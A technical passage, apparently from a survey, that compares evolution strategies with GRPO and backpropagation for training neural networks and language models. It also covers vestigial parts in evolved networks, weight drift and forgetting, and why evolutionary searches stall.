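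With the same amount of computation, evolution and reinforcement learning performed about equally well at 5 and 10 turns. At 15 turns, evolution solved 12.5 percentage points more puzzles than the best GRPO run. This matches the prediction, but the gap is only four of the 32 test puzzles. Zheng and colleagues averaged three rounds of testing, which reduces the effect of chance on the answers but not on the choice of puzzles. The result is encouraging but needs a larger test.

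Evolution also raised a 27-billion-weight model's success rate on website tasks from 29.5% to 36.2%. Improving the model's written instructions without changing its weights raised the rate to 33.9%, and combining the two methods raised it to 36.4%. About two-thirds of evolution's gain therefore required no weight training, so a developer should try better instructions first.

### Training a language model from scratch

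Sarkar and colleagues tested whether evolution can train a small language model from random weights, as well as fine-tune a network that already works. The model, EGG, is a recurrent network with six layers of 256 units that predicts text one character at a time. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinear step is clipping results to the 8-bit range. Ordinary backpropagation is poorly suited to such a network because rounding to an integer has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

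With a population of 1,048,576, EGG reached 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. Bits per byte is the average information still needed to identify the next byte of text after the model's prediction, so lower is better. Random guessing scores 8, and today's large language models score below 1 on ordinary text.

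It is hard to compare the two training methods from this result because the transformer also had a different architecture and used 32-bit numbers instead of integers. It learned by plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas engineers normally train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and usually works much better on them. The largest evolution run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the extra computation could be worthwhile when data are scarce and computation is plentiful.

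More usefully, the experiment showed that evolution can train an integer-only language model and that population size matters a great deal. With a population of two, the model did far worse on the same data. In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues converted a trained seven-billion-weight RWKV model to 8-bit weights, after which it could solve almost no GSM8K problems. They then used EGGROLL to bring its output probabilities closer to the original model's, and it could solve some of the problems again.

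EGGROLL's random changes take less computation than those of a standard evolution strategy, but they do not seem to make the search less effective. On 16 games and control tasks that networks learned from scratch, EGGROLL did about as well as the standard strategy on seven, better on seven and worse on two.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large language model that was pretrained by evolution and competes with gradient-trained ones. Pretraining suits gradients best because the text supplies a correct next token at every position, while an evolution strategy reduces all of this feedback to one score per candidate. The comparisons with reinforcement learning stop at 32 billion weights, so it is unknown how the methods compare on much larger models.

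### A decision rule

These questions are in the order in which they should settle the choice.

1. Are correct outputs available, and is every step from the weights to the error differentiable? If so, use gradient training. This covers pretraining and most image classification.

2. Where is the non-differentiable part? If it is only the reward, as when a program marks an answer right or wrong, GRPO still works. If it is inside the network, as with EGG's integer weights, or if the score depends on a relation between several separate outputs, evolution is the simpler choice.

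3. Does gradient training fit in memory? A seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Full training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, plus the intermediate results. Evolution needs little more memory than running the model. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on hardware where GRPO did not fit, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. If memory is the only obstacle, gradient training of small adapters is another option and deserves a trial first.

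4. How many actions come before the reward? For a single answer to a maths problem, start with GRPO. For tasks with 15 or more turns and a reward only at the end, include evolution in the trial. If every attempt fails, neither method has anything to learn from, and the task needs easier examples or a finer score.

5. Is there enough computation to score all the candidates? Multiply the population by the batch size and the number of generations. Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs needed three million answers, which takes almost 17 hours at 50 answers per second. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that standard evolution strategies often need substantial GPU-hours, which means long waits on a few processors. With many processors, evolution is easier to spread out.

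6. Will users take the first answer, or can they check many? GRPO is the better default for one answer. If a checker can test dozens of answers, or a vote can choose among them, evolution is the better default.

If both methods are still possible after these questions, a short trial on the actual task is more informative than the published rankings. Each method should get the same number of GPU-hours, its own hyperparameter search, and at least three runs with different random seeds. One set of problems should be used to choose the checkpoint, and a separate set to measure Pass@1 and Pass@K. A third set should test skills the model had before training, to check whether the better-performing method has caused it to lose any of them.

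## Finding vestigial parts

A network that performs well may contain parts that contribute nothing to its score. These parts use computation every time the network runs, and they can mislead anyone trying to work out how it functions. Methods that change a network's structure, such as NEAT, can add useless parts or keep parts that are no longer useful. In networks of fixed size, weights can keep changing without affecting performance on the task.

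### Vestigial parts, bloat and reuse

A vestigial structure is a part that persists after it has stopped contributing to fitness. Biologists use the term a little more loosely. *A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons* defines it as a structure that has lost a major ancestral function but may keep a minor one. Horses, for example, have small leg bones that no longer support a toe but still guide ligaments. The stricter definition is more practical for evolved networks, because a part with even a minor function may be worth keeping.

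Bloat is growth in size without a gain in fitness, and the added parts may never have had a function. Lehman and colleagues describe it in early experiments with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. The programs kept growing until testing them made the search extremely slow, yet researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

The useless code spread because it protected a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose a program needs 20 instructions and each child receives one random change. That change always hits a needed instruction if the program has no extra code, but only 20% of the time if it also has 80 useless instructions, so the larger program has more intact children. Improvement also slows down, because most changes have no effect. The protection disappears if each instruction mutates independently. With a 1% chance of change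 per instruction, all 20 needed ones stay intact with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, however much useless code surrounds them.

Other parts are idle without being vestigial or the result of growth. *NeuronSoup* (2026) describes an evolved network for recognising digits, in which signals follow paths through a shared pool of 384 hidden neurons. The network uses only 162 of its 512 input features, and only 266 of the hidden neurons carry signals. The other 118 may never have done anything useful, so a count of unused parts does not show how many are vestigial.

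An old part can also take on a new function, which biologists call exaptation. According to a leading theory, feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and later helped birds fly. A part that has lost its original function but gained a new one still contributes to fitness, so it is not vestigial in the stricter sense.

### Krčah's fin

The clearest digital example comes from Peter Krčah, who evolved simulated swimming creatures as well as the jumping ones described earlier. Some had small body parts that seemed carefully placed but had no obvious purpose. One swimmer had what looked like an ornamental fin on its back.

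Analysis of the creature's evolution showed that the fin had started as a large, randomly generated block, added very early. The block later interfered with the creature's movements. Krčah's mutations could resize or move a body part but never delete it. Over a series of mutations, the block shrank to the smallest size the program allowed and moved to where it slowed the swimmer least.

The block's original function is less certain. Lehman and colleagues mention no early function in their main account, but in their caption to a picture of the creature they write that the block was functionally important to an ancestor. If so, it is vestigial in the strict sense. The case also shows that careful placement is poor evidence of a useful function, because selection had adjusted the block's position only to reduce the harm it did.

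### Why useless parts persist

A part can persist because it can't be removed, as with the fin, or because removing it brings no benefit. If the fitness function measures only performance, a network with an idle unit scores the same as one without it. Whether the unit stays then depends on chance and on how often mutations add and delete units. If additions are more common, idle units can accumulate even though selection doesn't favour them.

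Even a harmful part can persist if removing it would break something else. Researchers using Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, studied genes for secreting a molecule that helped all nearby organisms but reduced the fitness of the one producing it. They first kept this fitness penalty low so that secretion would evolve, then raised it. Most populations quickly lost the genes, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In these populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with essential metabolic genes, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to destroy an essential gene too. The secretion genes still worked, so they were not vestigial, but a vestigial part could persist for the same reason.

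Animal development may have a similar constraint. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* notes that many lost body parts still begin to form in the embryo and then degenerate. The genes that start a part's development are highly interconnected, which may make it easier to break the part down later than to prevent it from forming.

### Disconnected units and inactive genes

Vestigial units appear in a neural network when its task changes. In *Neuroevolutionary Transfer Learning of Deep Recurrent Neural Networks through Network-Aware Adaptation* (2021), ElSaid, Karns and colleagues took networks that predict readings such as exhaust temperature and transferred them between types of aircraft. They used EXAMM, a method that evolves the structure of recurrent networks and trains each candidate's weights by backpropagation. The twin-engine Piper PA-44 has 11 sensor readings, mostly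 from its second engine, that the two single-engine aircraft in the study lack. A network transferred from the PA-44 to one of these aircraft loses those inputs, and hidden units that depended on them may lose their only source of information.

After deleting the unused inputs and outputs, the program checks whether every hidden unit and connection has a path from an input and a path to an output. It labels any that lack one or both paths as vestigial and disables them. These parts are vestigial in the strict sense if they helped with the old task. Disabling a unit that cannot reach an output does not affect the predictions, but a unit that has lost all its inputs can still send a constant signal forward, so disabling it may change the predictions until the network is retrained.

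EXAMM keeps the disabled parts. *Investigating Recurrent Neural Network Memory Structures using Neuro-Evolution* (2019) explains that a disabled connection stays in the network's description and that a later mutation can enable it again. ElSaid and colleagues argue that this makes it easy to reuse circuits the network has already learned.

Inactivity is a less reliable sign that a part is vestigial when a network grows from a set of genes. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami studied Norgev, a system in which simulated cells divide and grow connections according to their genes. They started from a hand-written genome whose network computed NAND, a logical function that is false only when both inputs are true, and evolved networks to compute two NANDs from three inputs.

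In the simpler of the two solutions, Hampton and Adami marked as junk some pieces of the genes that appeared useless. Most of the connections from the central sensor were also unused. But one gene was active for only about the first three time steps, when it made cells grow connections that the finished circuit needed. Another gene produced the first new cells and then shut off permanently. Someone who examined only the mature network could mistake both genes for vestigial ones. To test whether such a gene is needed, a researcher has to delete it and grow the network again.

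### Tracing connections is not enough

Tracing connections is a quick way to find parts that may be vestigial, but it can misidentify them. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells on a physical, reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. By generation 5,000, it appeared to do so perfectly.

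Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. Thompson then wrote a program that picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value, and kept the change if fitness did not fall. The circuit needed only 32 cells, so many of the connected ones were unnecessary. However, some of the 32 had no path to the output, and fixing the value of one of these still severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that the disconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

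A network that runs in software has no stray electrical effects, so tracing is more reliable there, provided it covers every operation. For example, many networks rescale each unit's value using the values of other units in the same layer, and a diagram of the weights alone would not show that influence.

### Removing parts alone and together

Removing a part and rescoring the network measures the part's effect directly but can miss small losses. In one corner of Thompson's circuit, holding any single cell constant lowered fitness too little for the program to detect, but holding all of them constant caused a noticeable loss. Each reduced network should therefore be compared with the original, because small losses can add up unnoticed if it is compared only with the previous version.

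Backup parts cause a different error. Suppose a network scores 10 if either unit A or unit B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 10, so both appear useless, but removing both reduces it to 0.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, takes such combinations into account. It is the average loss caused by removing a part, over all possible removal orders. If A is removed first, removing it causes a loss of 0 and then removing B causes a loss of 10. If B is removed first, the losses are reversed. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of 5.

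Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied this measure to a 19-neuron network that NEAT had evolved to play Space Invaders. Nineteen neurons can be removed in 2¹⁹ (524,288) combinations, so they sampled 1,000 orders of removal. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Neuron 0 represented the choice to do nothing, and its self-connection kept its activity low. Without that connection, another input made the neuron so active that the network chose to do nothing far too often. Cutting this input as well restored performance.

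Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value in the network, yet removing it alone did little harm. Shapley values are therefore better for explaining how a network works than for deciding what to delete. A value near zero does not prove that a part is useless either, because the part's benefits in some combinations can cancel the harm it does in others. Whether to delete a part should depend on how well the network performs without it.

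### Changing the conditions and checking ancestors

A part may also be useful only under conditions that the test leaves out. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but at 23.5 °C and 43 °C its output became unsteady for one of the two tones. A part that helps a circuit cope with heat would appear useless in a cool laboratory. Units that help a robot stand up after a fall will appear useless if every test ends when the robot falls. Tests should put the full and reduced networks through the same wide range of conditions, including rare ones.

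These tests can show that a part is useless now. To find out whether it is vestigial, the researcher also removes it from several of the final network's ancestors and checks whether it was once useful. This requires saving networks throughout the run, or saving the random seeds needed to rebuild them, as Such and colleagues did. NEAT's historical markings make it easier to identify the same connection in different generations.

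| Effect of removal in ancestors | Effect of removal in the final network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness falls | None, or fitness rises | Vestigial part |
| None | None | Part that never had a function; bloat if such parts have made the network grow |
| Fitness falls | Fitness falls, but a different ability suffers | Old part with a new use |
| None | Fitness falls | Part that became useful later |

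Researchers should score each ancestor on the task it faced at the time. Otherwise, a unit that once handled a second engine might appear never to have had a function. Even complete records may not be enough to explain what a part does. Hampton and Adami could inspect every gene and cell in their more complex solution but could not determine how it worked.

### Pruning, deletion and connection costs

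The simplest remedy is to prune the parts that pass all these tests after the search ends. Thompson's program provides a workable procedure, and brief further training can repair small losses. Pruning makes the final network smaller but does not help the search, which has already spent time testing the useless parts.

Deletion mutations can remove parts during the search. *Neuroevolution of Recurrent Architectures on Control Tasks* (2023) describes one that deletes a random hidden unit and all its connections, then deletes any other hidden unit left disconnected. In one example, deleting the second of two hidden units removes the first unit's only input, so the program deletes both.

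Removing a useful unit can cause a sudden loss of fitness. *On Comparison between Evolutionary Programming Network-based Learning and Novel Evolution Strategy* (2013) describes a method that briefly retrains a network after each deletion. If the smaller network is better than the worst member of the population, it replaces that member. Otherwise the method tries deleting connections, and it tries adding parts only if that fails too.

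Permanent deletion also has a disadvantage, because an unused part may become useful again. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) found that some vestigial behaviours in animals reduce fitness, while others preserve variation that selection can later act on. Disabling parts, as EXAMM does, is therefore a reasonable compromise when the task is likely to change, but deletion is simpler when the task is fixed.

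Deletion mutations make removal possible but don't favour smaller networks when scores are equal, whereas a connection cost does. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this with small networks whose task was to detect, from eight pixels, whether there was an object on both the left and the right. One group evolved for performance alone. In the other, selection also favoured a lower total connection cost, based on squared length, but applied this criterion only 25% of the time. Each group had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

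| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Q measures how much more often connections fall within clusters of units than they would by chance. The networks evolved with a penalty on connection length also had fewer units and connections. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Adding a random second objective did not, so the benefit did not come simply from selecting for two objectives at once.

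This is good evidence that a connection cost can produce smaller networks without lowering performance, at least on small tasks that divide naturally into parts. The reason these networks adapted faster to a second task is less clear. All the networks compared had already solved the first task perfectly, so the difference did not come from better starting scores. But the cost still applied during the second task, so the faster adaptation may have come from the networks' existing structure, the continuing cost, or both.

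Clune and colleagues did not count vestigial parts, and a size penalty does not guarantee their removal. Hampton and Adami selected slightly for small genomes and few neurons, yet their simpler solution still contained junk. If the penalty is too low, random variation in scores can hide the advantage of losing one idle connection. If it is too high, the search may remove new structure before it becomes useful. The safest way to choose a penalty is to try several in short runs and compare both task performance and network size.

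## Measuring weight changes that do not affect the task

A search over a network of fixed size changes only the weights, without adding or removing parts. An evolution strategy changes every weight in each generation, including those that don't affect the score, and the changes to those weights accumulate as drift. Drift differs from a vestigial part, which once contributed to fitness, because most of the changes that make up drift never did.

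A weight change that is neutral under one fitness function may not be neutral under another. In a pretrained language model, a weight that has no effect on arithmetic puzzles may help the model answer questions about history. Drift that does not affect the trained task can therefore damage other skills.

### How far a random walk goes

Hoy and colleagues worked out how far drift carries a network. Suppose a weight has no effect on the score. In each generation, the update changes it by (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where zᵢ is candidate i's z-score and εᵢ is candidate i's random number for this weight. The z-scores are independent of these random numbers, because the weight does not affect the score. The expected distance follows in four steps:

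1. For given z-scores, the change is a weighted sum of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It therefore has mean 0 and variance (α²/N²) Σ zᵢ².
2. The z-scores have a variance of 1 by construction, so Σ zᵢ² = N and the variance of the change is α²/N.
3. Changes in different generations are independent, so their variances add up. After T generations the variance is α²T/N.
4. Adding this up over d such weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting point W₀:

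E|W_T − W₀|² = α²Td/N

This is a random walk, so the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of generations, T. Four times as many generations move the network only twice as far. The same is true of any flat direction, meaning a combination of weights that can change together without affecting the score.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, for 100 generations each, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The model has about four billion weights. If every direction were flat, the squared distance after the first task would be 0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30 = 7,500, and the distance 86.6. They measured 87.28. The formula also fits the later tasks:

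| Tasks completed | Generations | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Countdown, maths | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Countdown, maths, chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| All four, including BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula has no adjustable constants, so an error below 1% is impressive. In longer runs of 500 generations on one task, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly. The slope was 3.6% below the prediction for the Qwen model and 2.4% above it for Llama-3.2-3B.

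The distance the weights move is almost useless as a measure of learning, because nearly all the movement in each generation is perpendicular to the gradient. The weights would move almost as far in a run that learned nothing as in a successful one.

### Directions that are not flat

A weight does not drift freely if fitness curves downwards on both sides of its best value. Each update then tends to pull the weight back, multiplying its distance from that value by some factor γ below 1. In Hoy and colleagues' simplified model, the weight's variance levels off at (α²/N)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, that is about the variance that five generations of free drift would produce, however long the run lasts.

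The exceptions they found were mostly normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer and make up a tiny share of all weights. In the Llama model, these typically passed 90% of their final squared distance by about generation 130, whereas steady growth would have reached that point at generation 450. In the Qwen model, many moved further than predicted. Ba and colleagues also found that normalisation weights accounted for 72 of the 100 largest changes in an evolved Llama model. Rounding may be part of the reason. In another of their models, 144 weights shared exactly the same maximum change, 1/64, which would be unlikely unless the computer stored large weights in coarse steps.

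Flatness can also change during training. Dailey and colleagues found that random weight changes had little effect on the original model's average score, but consistently lowered the score of the model after 100 generations of training, and lowered it by more after 500.

At the usual settings of α = σ/2 and N = 30, a network's accumulated drift becomes as long as one candidate's random change after 4 × 30 = 120 generations. The central network can therefore drift further than the length of a candidate's change and still perform well, while a new random change as long as the drift makes it worse. This is probably because selection corrects drift that harms the trained task as it arises. Selection does not protect skills that the fitness function leaves out in this way.

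### Two distant solutions without a barrier

Evolution and GRPO change a model's weights in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two total changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.0001 after the first task and 0.00027 after the fourth. A random direction in four billion dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.000016 with any fixed direction, so these values are 6 to 17 times what chance would produce. The two methods therefore appear to share a small useful component, which drift almost completely hides.

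About 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with less than 4% under evolution.

Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two solutions in proportions of 25 to 75, 50 to 50 and 75 to 25 to find out whether a region of poor networks lies between them. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed close to, or above, a straight line between the accuracies of the two original networks, as we would expect if the solutions differ mainly along flat directions. Uriot and Izzo's averaged networks had failed completely, but the networks they averaged started from different random weights, whereas Hoy and colleagues' two solutions came from the same pretrained model. The mixtures were tested only on the trained tasks, so the results do not show that the drift was harmless to anything else.

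### Removing the small changes

Ba and colleagues tested directly whether a trained network needs all its weight changes. In models trained with an evolution strategy, they reset every weight that had changed by less than a chosen threshold to its original value. A threshold of 0.0015 undid 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model. Accuracy on the trained task remained broadly stable as the threshold rose, and fell noticeably only when very few changes were left.

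They conclude that a small set of larger changes produces most of the improvement. This is plausible, since Gan and Isola cite an experiment in which adjusting only 13 numbers taught a model mathematical reasoning. But the small number of large changes is not evidence for it, because a random walk alone would produce much the same pattern. In the three models trained on GSM8K, 78–79% of changes were below 0.001, 92–93% below 0.0015 and about 98% below 0.002. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0008 would give 79%, 94% and 99%.

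A change is also more likely to be large if drift and useful movement happened to point the same way. If the useful movement were spread thinly over all the weights, keeping the largest 6% of changes would still preserve about a third of it. Resetting the same share of weights at random would help separate the two explanations. The test does show that most individual changes are unnecessary for the trained task, though it does not identify the ones that matter.

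### Whether drift destroys earlier skills

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. With evolution, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The researchers attribute the decline to the size and density of evolution's weight changes. The timing fits this explanation, because the weights keep drifting after learning has stopped. But the weights' distance from their starting point increases with training time whether or not it causes the decline, and the study covered only one model, one training task and one benchmark.

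Hoy and colleagues used two broader tests while training on their four tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under evolution and fell 1.3 under GRPO. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after evolution had trained on it to 64.9% three tasks later, although the final figure varied by almost nine points between runs. Countdown accuracy held steady under GRPO.

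A further experiment moved the weights along the direction of the total change that evolution made, and found that the damage to MMLU and IFEval scores resembled the damage from moving them in random directions. This supports drift as a cause more directly than the timing does, because random directions involve no training.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety training, provides a way to calculate such damage. In the null model of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, and the expected loss is proportional to the average curvature. Real fine-tuning departs from this model systematically, but drift comes close to its assumption. If F describes how sharply the loss on some other skill curves, drift with a variance of α²T/N per weight should raise that loss by:

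(α²T/2N) tr(F)

The number of weights affects the predicted damage only through the total curvature, tr(F). The formula also predicts the same damage every 100 generations, but MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points over the four tasks, so the choice of task, or chance, must also have contributed.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), who work in the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues, argue in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* that the damage is temporary. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by eight points in the first 300 generations and was back at its original level by generation 500. The skill returned without being retrained, so it cannot have been erased.

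However, not every run recovered. Across three runs, HellaSwag accuracy ended an average of 8.2 points below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Some of the loss may also come from how the answers were formatted. The scoring program took the first digit from 0 to 3 in the output as the model's choice, so a model that began by discussing the options could be marked wrong on questions it could answer.

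Schweighofer and colleagues also show that GRPO can cause forgetting. When they trained the same model on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, its GSM8K score fell by an average of 10.1 points with GRPO and 0.3 with evolution. Evolution with a population of 30 still appears to cause more forgetting overall, since the median change in an earlier skill across all their combinations of models and tasks was −2.5 points, compared with +0.3 for GRPO.

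Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' run to overfitting on a small training set. In Ba and colleagues' own GSM8K runs, which made two passes through the training problems instead of using 200 examples, average single-answer accuracy on the five other tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points for the three models. Evolution can therefore leave other skills largely intact. Their comparison did not vary training set size on its own, so it cannot establish that the larger training set was the reason.

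Schweighofer and colleagues trained on the same 200 examples with populations of 30, 128 and 256, and forgetting nearly disappeared on average at the larger sizes. The larger populations did not avoid forgetting by learning less, since their Countdown accuracy was slightly higher. Overfitting to the 200 examples cannot be the main cause of forgetting, because the same examples caused so little of it with a larger population.

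Differences in drift can account for much of the disagreement. The typical drift of a single weight is α√(T/N), and the bell curve fitted to Ba and colleagues' changes gives an estimate for their runs:

| Run | Typical change per weight | Change in other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 256 | 0.0007 | +0.3 points, six tasks |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | about 0.0008 | −0.5 to +1.5 points, five tasks |
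| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 128 | 0.0010 | −0.6 points, six tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, after one task | 0.0014 | −0.5 points, MMLU |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 30 | 0.0020 | −5.2 points, six tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, after four tasks | 0.0027 | −3.7 points, MMLU |

The models and tests differ, so the table does not establish a safe limit. Still, the runs with little forgetting are the ones with little drift, and Ba and colleagues' good results are about what one would expect given how little their weights moved. Random drift is currently the best explanation for most of the extra forgetting in evolutionary search.

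### What to monitor

The distance |W − W₀| takes little computation and helps find bugs in the program. It should be close to α√(Td/N). A much larger value may mean that the program subtracted different random numbers from the ones it added, and a much smaller one may mean that rounding is erasing the updates.

Distance from the original model is a poor measure of harm when comparing different methods. Even with large populations, Schweighofer and colleagues' evolved networks were more than ten times as far from the original model as the GRPO network, yet KL divergence from the original on earlier tasks was about the same. On Countdown itself, GRPO shifted the probabilities much more. Measuring KL divergence on prompts unrelated to the training task can therefore give an early warning that a skill may have been lost, but only testing the skill shows whether it has.

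It makes sense to score the central network about every 50 generations on several skills outside the fitness function, including general knowledge, instruction following and any task from earlier training. More than one benchmark is needed because MMLU and IFEval scores moved in opposite directions in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, as are repeated runs when results vary by nine points between them. If a score falls, reading some of the answers will show whether the model has lost knowledge or only changed how it formats them.

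### Limiting the drift

A larger population reduces drift in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many candidates halve the distance. This holds only if α and the number of generations stay the same. In Dailey and colleagues' linear model, each generation moves the network about α along the gradient, or P = αT in total if the gradient keeps its direction. Substituting α = P/T into the drift formula gives:

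E|W_T − W₀|² = P²d/(TN)

TN is the total number of candidates scored. For the same useful progress, doubling the population therefore reduces drift as much as halving α and doubling the number of generations, and both options double the computation. Doubling the population and α while halving the number of generations requires no extra computation, but leaves the drift unchanged.

Stopping a run earlier reduces the expected distance, with little loss of accuracy if accuracy has almost levelled off. If Abdi and colleagues had stopped at generation 200, when Countdown accuracy had reached that point, the expected distance would have been 37% shorter than at generation 500. Hoy and colleagues' chemistry results show that stopping while accuracy is still improving lowers the final accuracy.

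Schweighofer and colleagues propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the network back towards the original model after each update:

W ← W − αλ(W − W₀)

The experiment used α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, so each generation removes 0.5% of the accumulated change. Drift levels off when this removal balances the new random movement. In flat directions, it levels off at the distance an ordinary run covers in about 99 generations, which is 45% of the distance an ordinary run covers in 500. The measured distance leveled off at about the same value as with a population of 128, for which the drift formula gives 48%.

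With N = 30, this reduced the average loss on the six other tasks from 5.2 points to 1.0, while the gain on Countdown fell only from 45.3 to 43.8 points. A variant that moves every weight back by a small fixed amount worked about as well. The training examples and population size were unchanged, so these results are further evidence that drift caused the forgetting. The same λ also worked on Llama-3.2-3B, where the average loss fell from 4.4 to 0.7 points after Countdown training and from 3.9 to 0.8 after ProofWriter training.

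The method needs a copy of the original weights, which Schweighofer and colleagues kept in ordinary memory and sent to the graphics processor one layer at a time. This added 1–2% to the running time. If λ is too large, the decay also removes useful changes. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until accuracy on the trained task matches that of a run without decay.

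Another option is to search fewer directions. *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first ran seven GRPO steps on each of several subsets of the training data, then used CMA-ES to choose how to combine the resulting weight changes. For a model with half a billion weights, this left 960 numbers to search, and the network could not drift outside those combinations. The method scored up to one percentage point higher than GRPO on maths, but it needs backpropagation, so it loses part of evolution's memory advantage.

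*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) proposes restricting each update to the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect on its inputs. The method does not depend on a particular optimiser, so an evolution strategy could use it. However, the reported gains come from supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation.

For most runs, anchored weight decay is the easiest remedy to try first. It has been tested on skills with checkable answers, but Schweighofer and colleagues have not tested whether it preserves a model's safety training. Anyone fine-tuning a model for public use should measure that separately, before and after the run.

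## Diagnosing a dead end

A search has reached a dead end when better solutions exist but none of the steps it would accept lead to them. A flat fitness curve alone does not establish this, because the score may already be at its maximum, all the candidates may tie, or an evolution strategy may be jumping back and forth across a peak because its update scale α is too large. Evidence that a better solution exists usually comes from outside the run, such as a higher score on the same task from another run or method.

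A search can reach a dead end because the population has lost its variety, because the score leads away from the goal, or because selection removes an intermediate step needed to reach the goal. A remedy for one cause may not fix another.

### Lost diversity

Suppose a genetic algorithm has 64 candidates with different scores. In each generation, it keeps the better half and replaces each survivor with two identical copies. The number of copies of the best candidate doubles each generation, so after six generations all 64 candidates are copies of it. The others have disappeared, including any that might have led to something better. If the algorithm kept only the best quarter and made four copies of each, this would take three generations. Researchers call it premature convergence when the candidates become identical before the search has found a good solution.

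Once all the candidates are variations on one ancestor, mutation keeps adding small differences, but crossover contributes little because the two parents are nearly the same.

When a population loses diversity, its average fitness climbs towards the best fitness and the spread of scores shrinks. The spread of the weights is a poor guide, since drift can keep it wide while the networks all behave alike. Better measures are the number of distinct behaviours when every candidate runs on the same inputs, and the number of first-generation members that still have descendants. If both fall to one or two shortly before fitness levels off, lost diversity is the likely cause of the plateau.

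An evolution strategy creates new variants of its central network in every generation, so it cannot lose diversity in quite this way, but its candidates can still behave too similarly. Ba and colleagues show that, for small σ, the average difference between the candidates' answer probabilities is proportional to σ²(1 − 1/N). Doubling σ therefore makes the answers about four times as varied by this measure, while raising N from 30 to 300 adds only 3%.

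The usual remedies are a larger population, weaker selection, or a rule that restricts competition, such as NEAT's division of networks into species. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) lists other such rules, including one that lets networks compete only with those of a similar genetic age, so that a new lineage has time to improve before it competes with an old one. All these methods still favour high scores, so they help little when the score is misleading.

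### A deceptive score

Lehman and Stanley compare a deceptive score to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The fingers come free only if the wearer first pushes them further in. A score based on the distance between the fingers would penalise that first step.

The idea of searching without a goal grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture, and the site varied the networks using a version of NEAT. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and then saw their offspring. Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding an alien face when its round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. He kept breeding and ended up with a car, which he thought he would never have reached by aiming for one.

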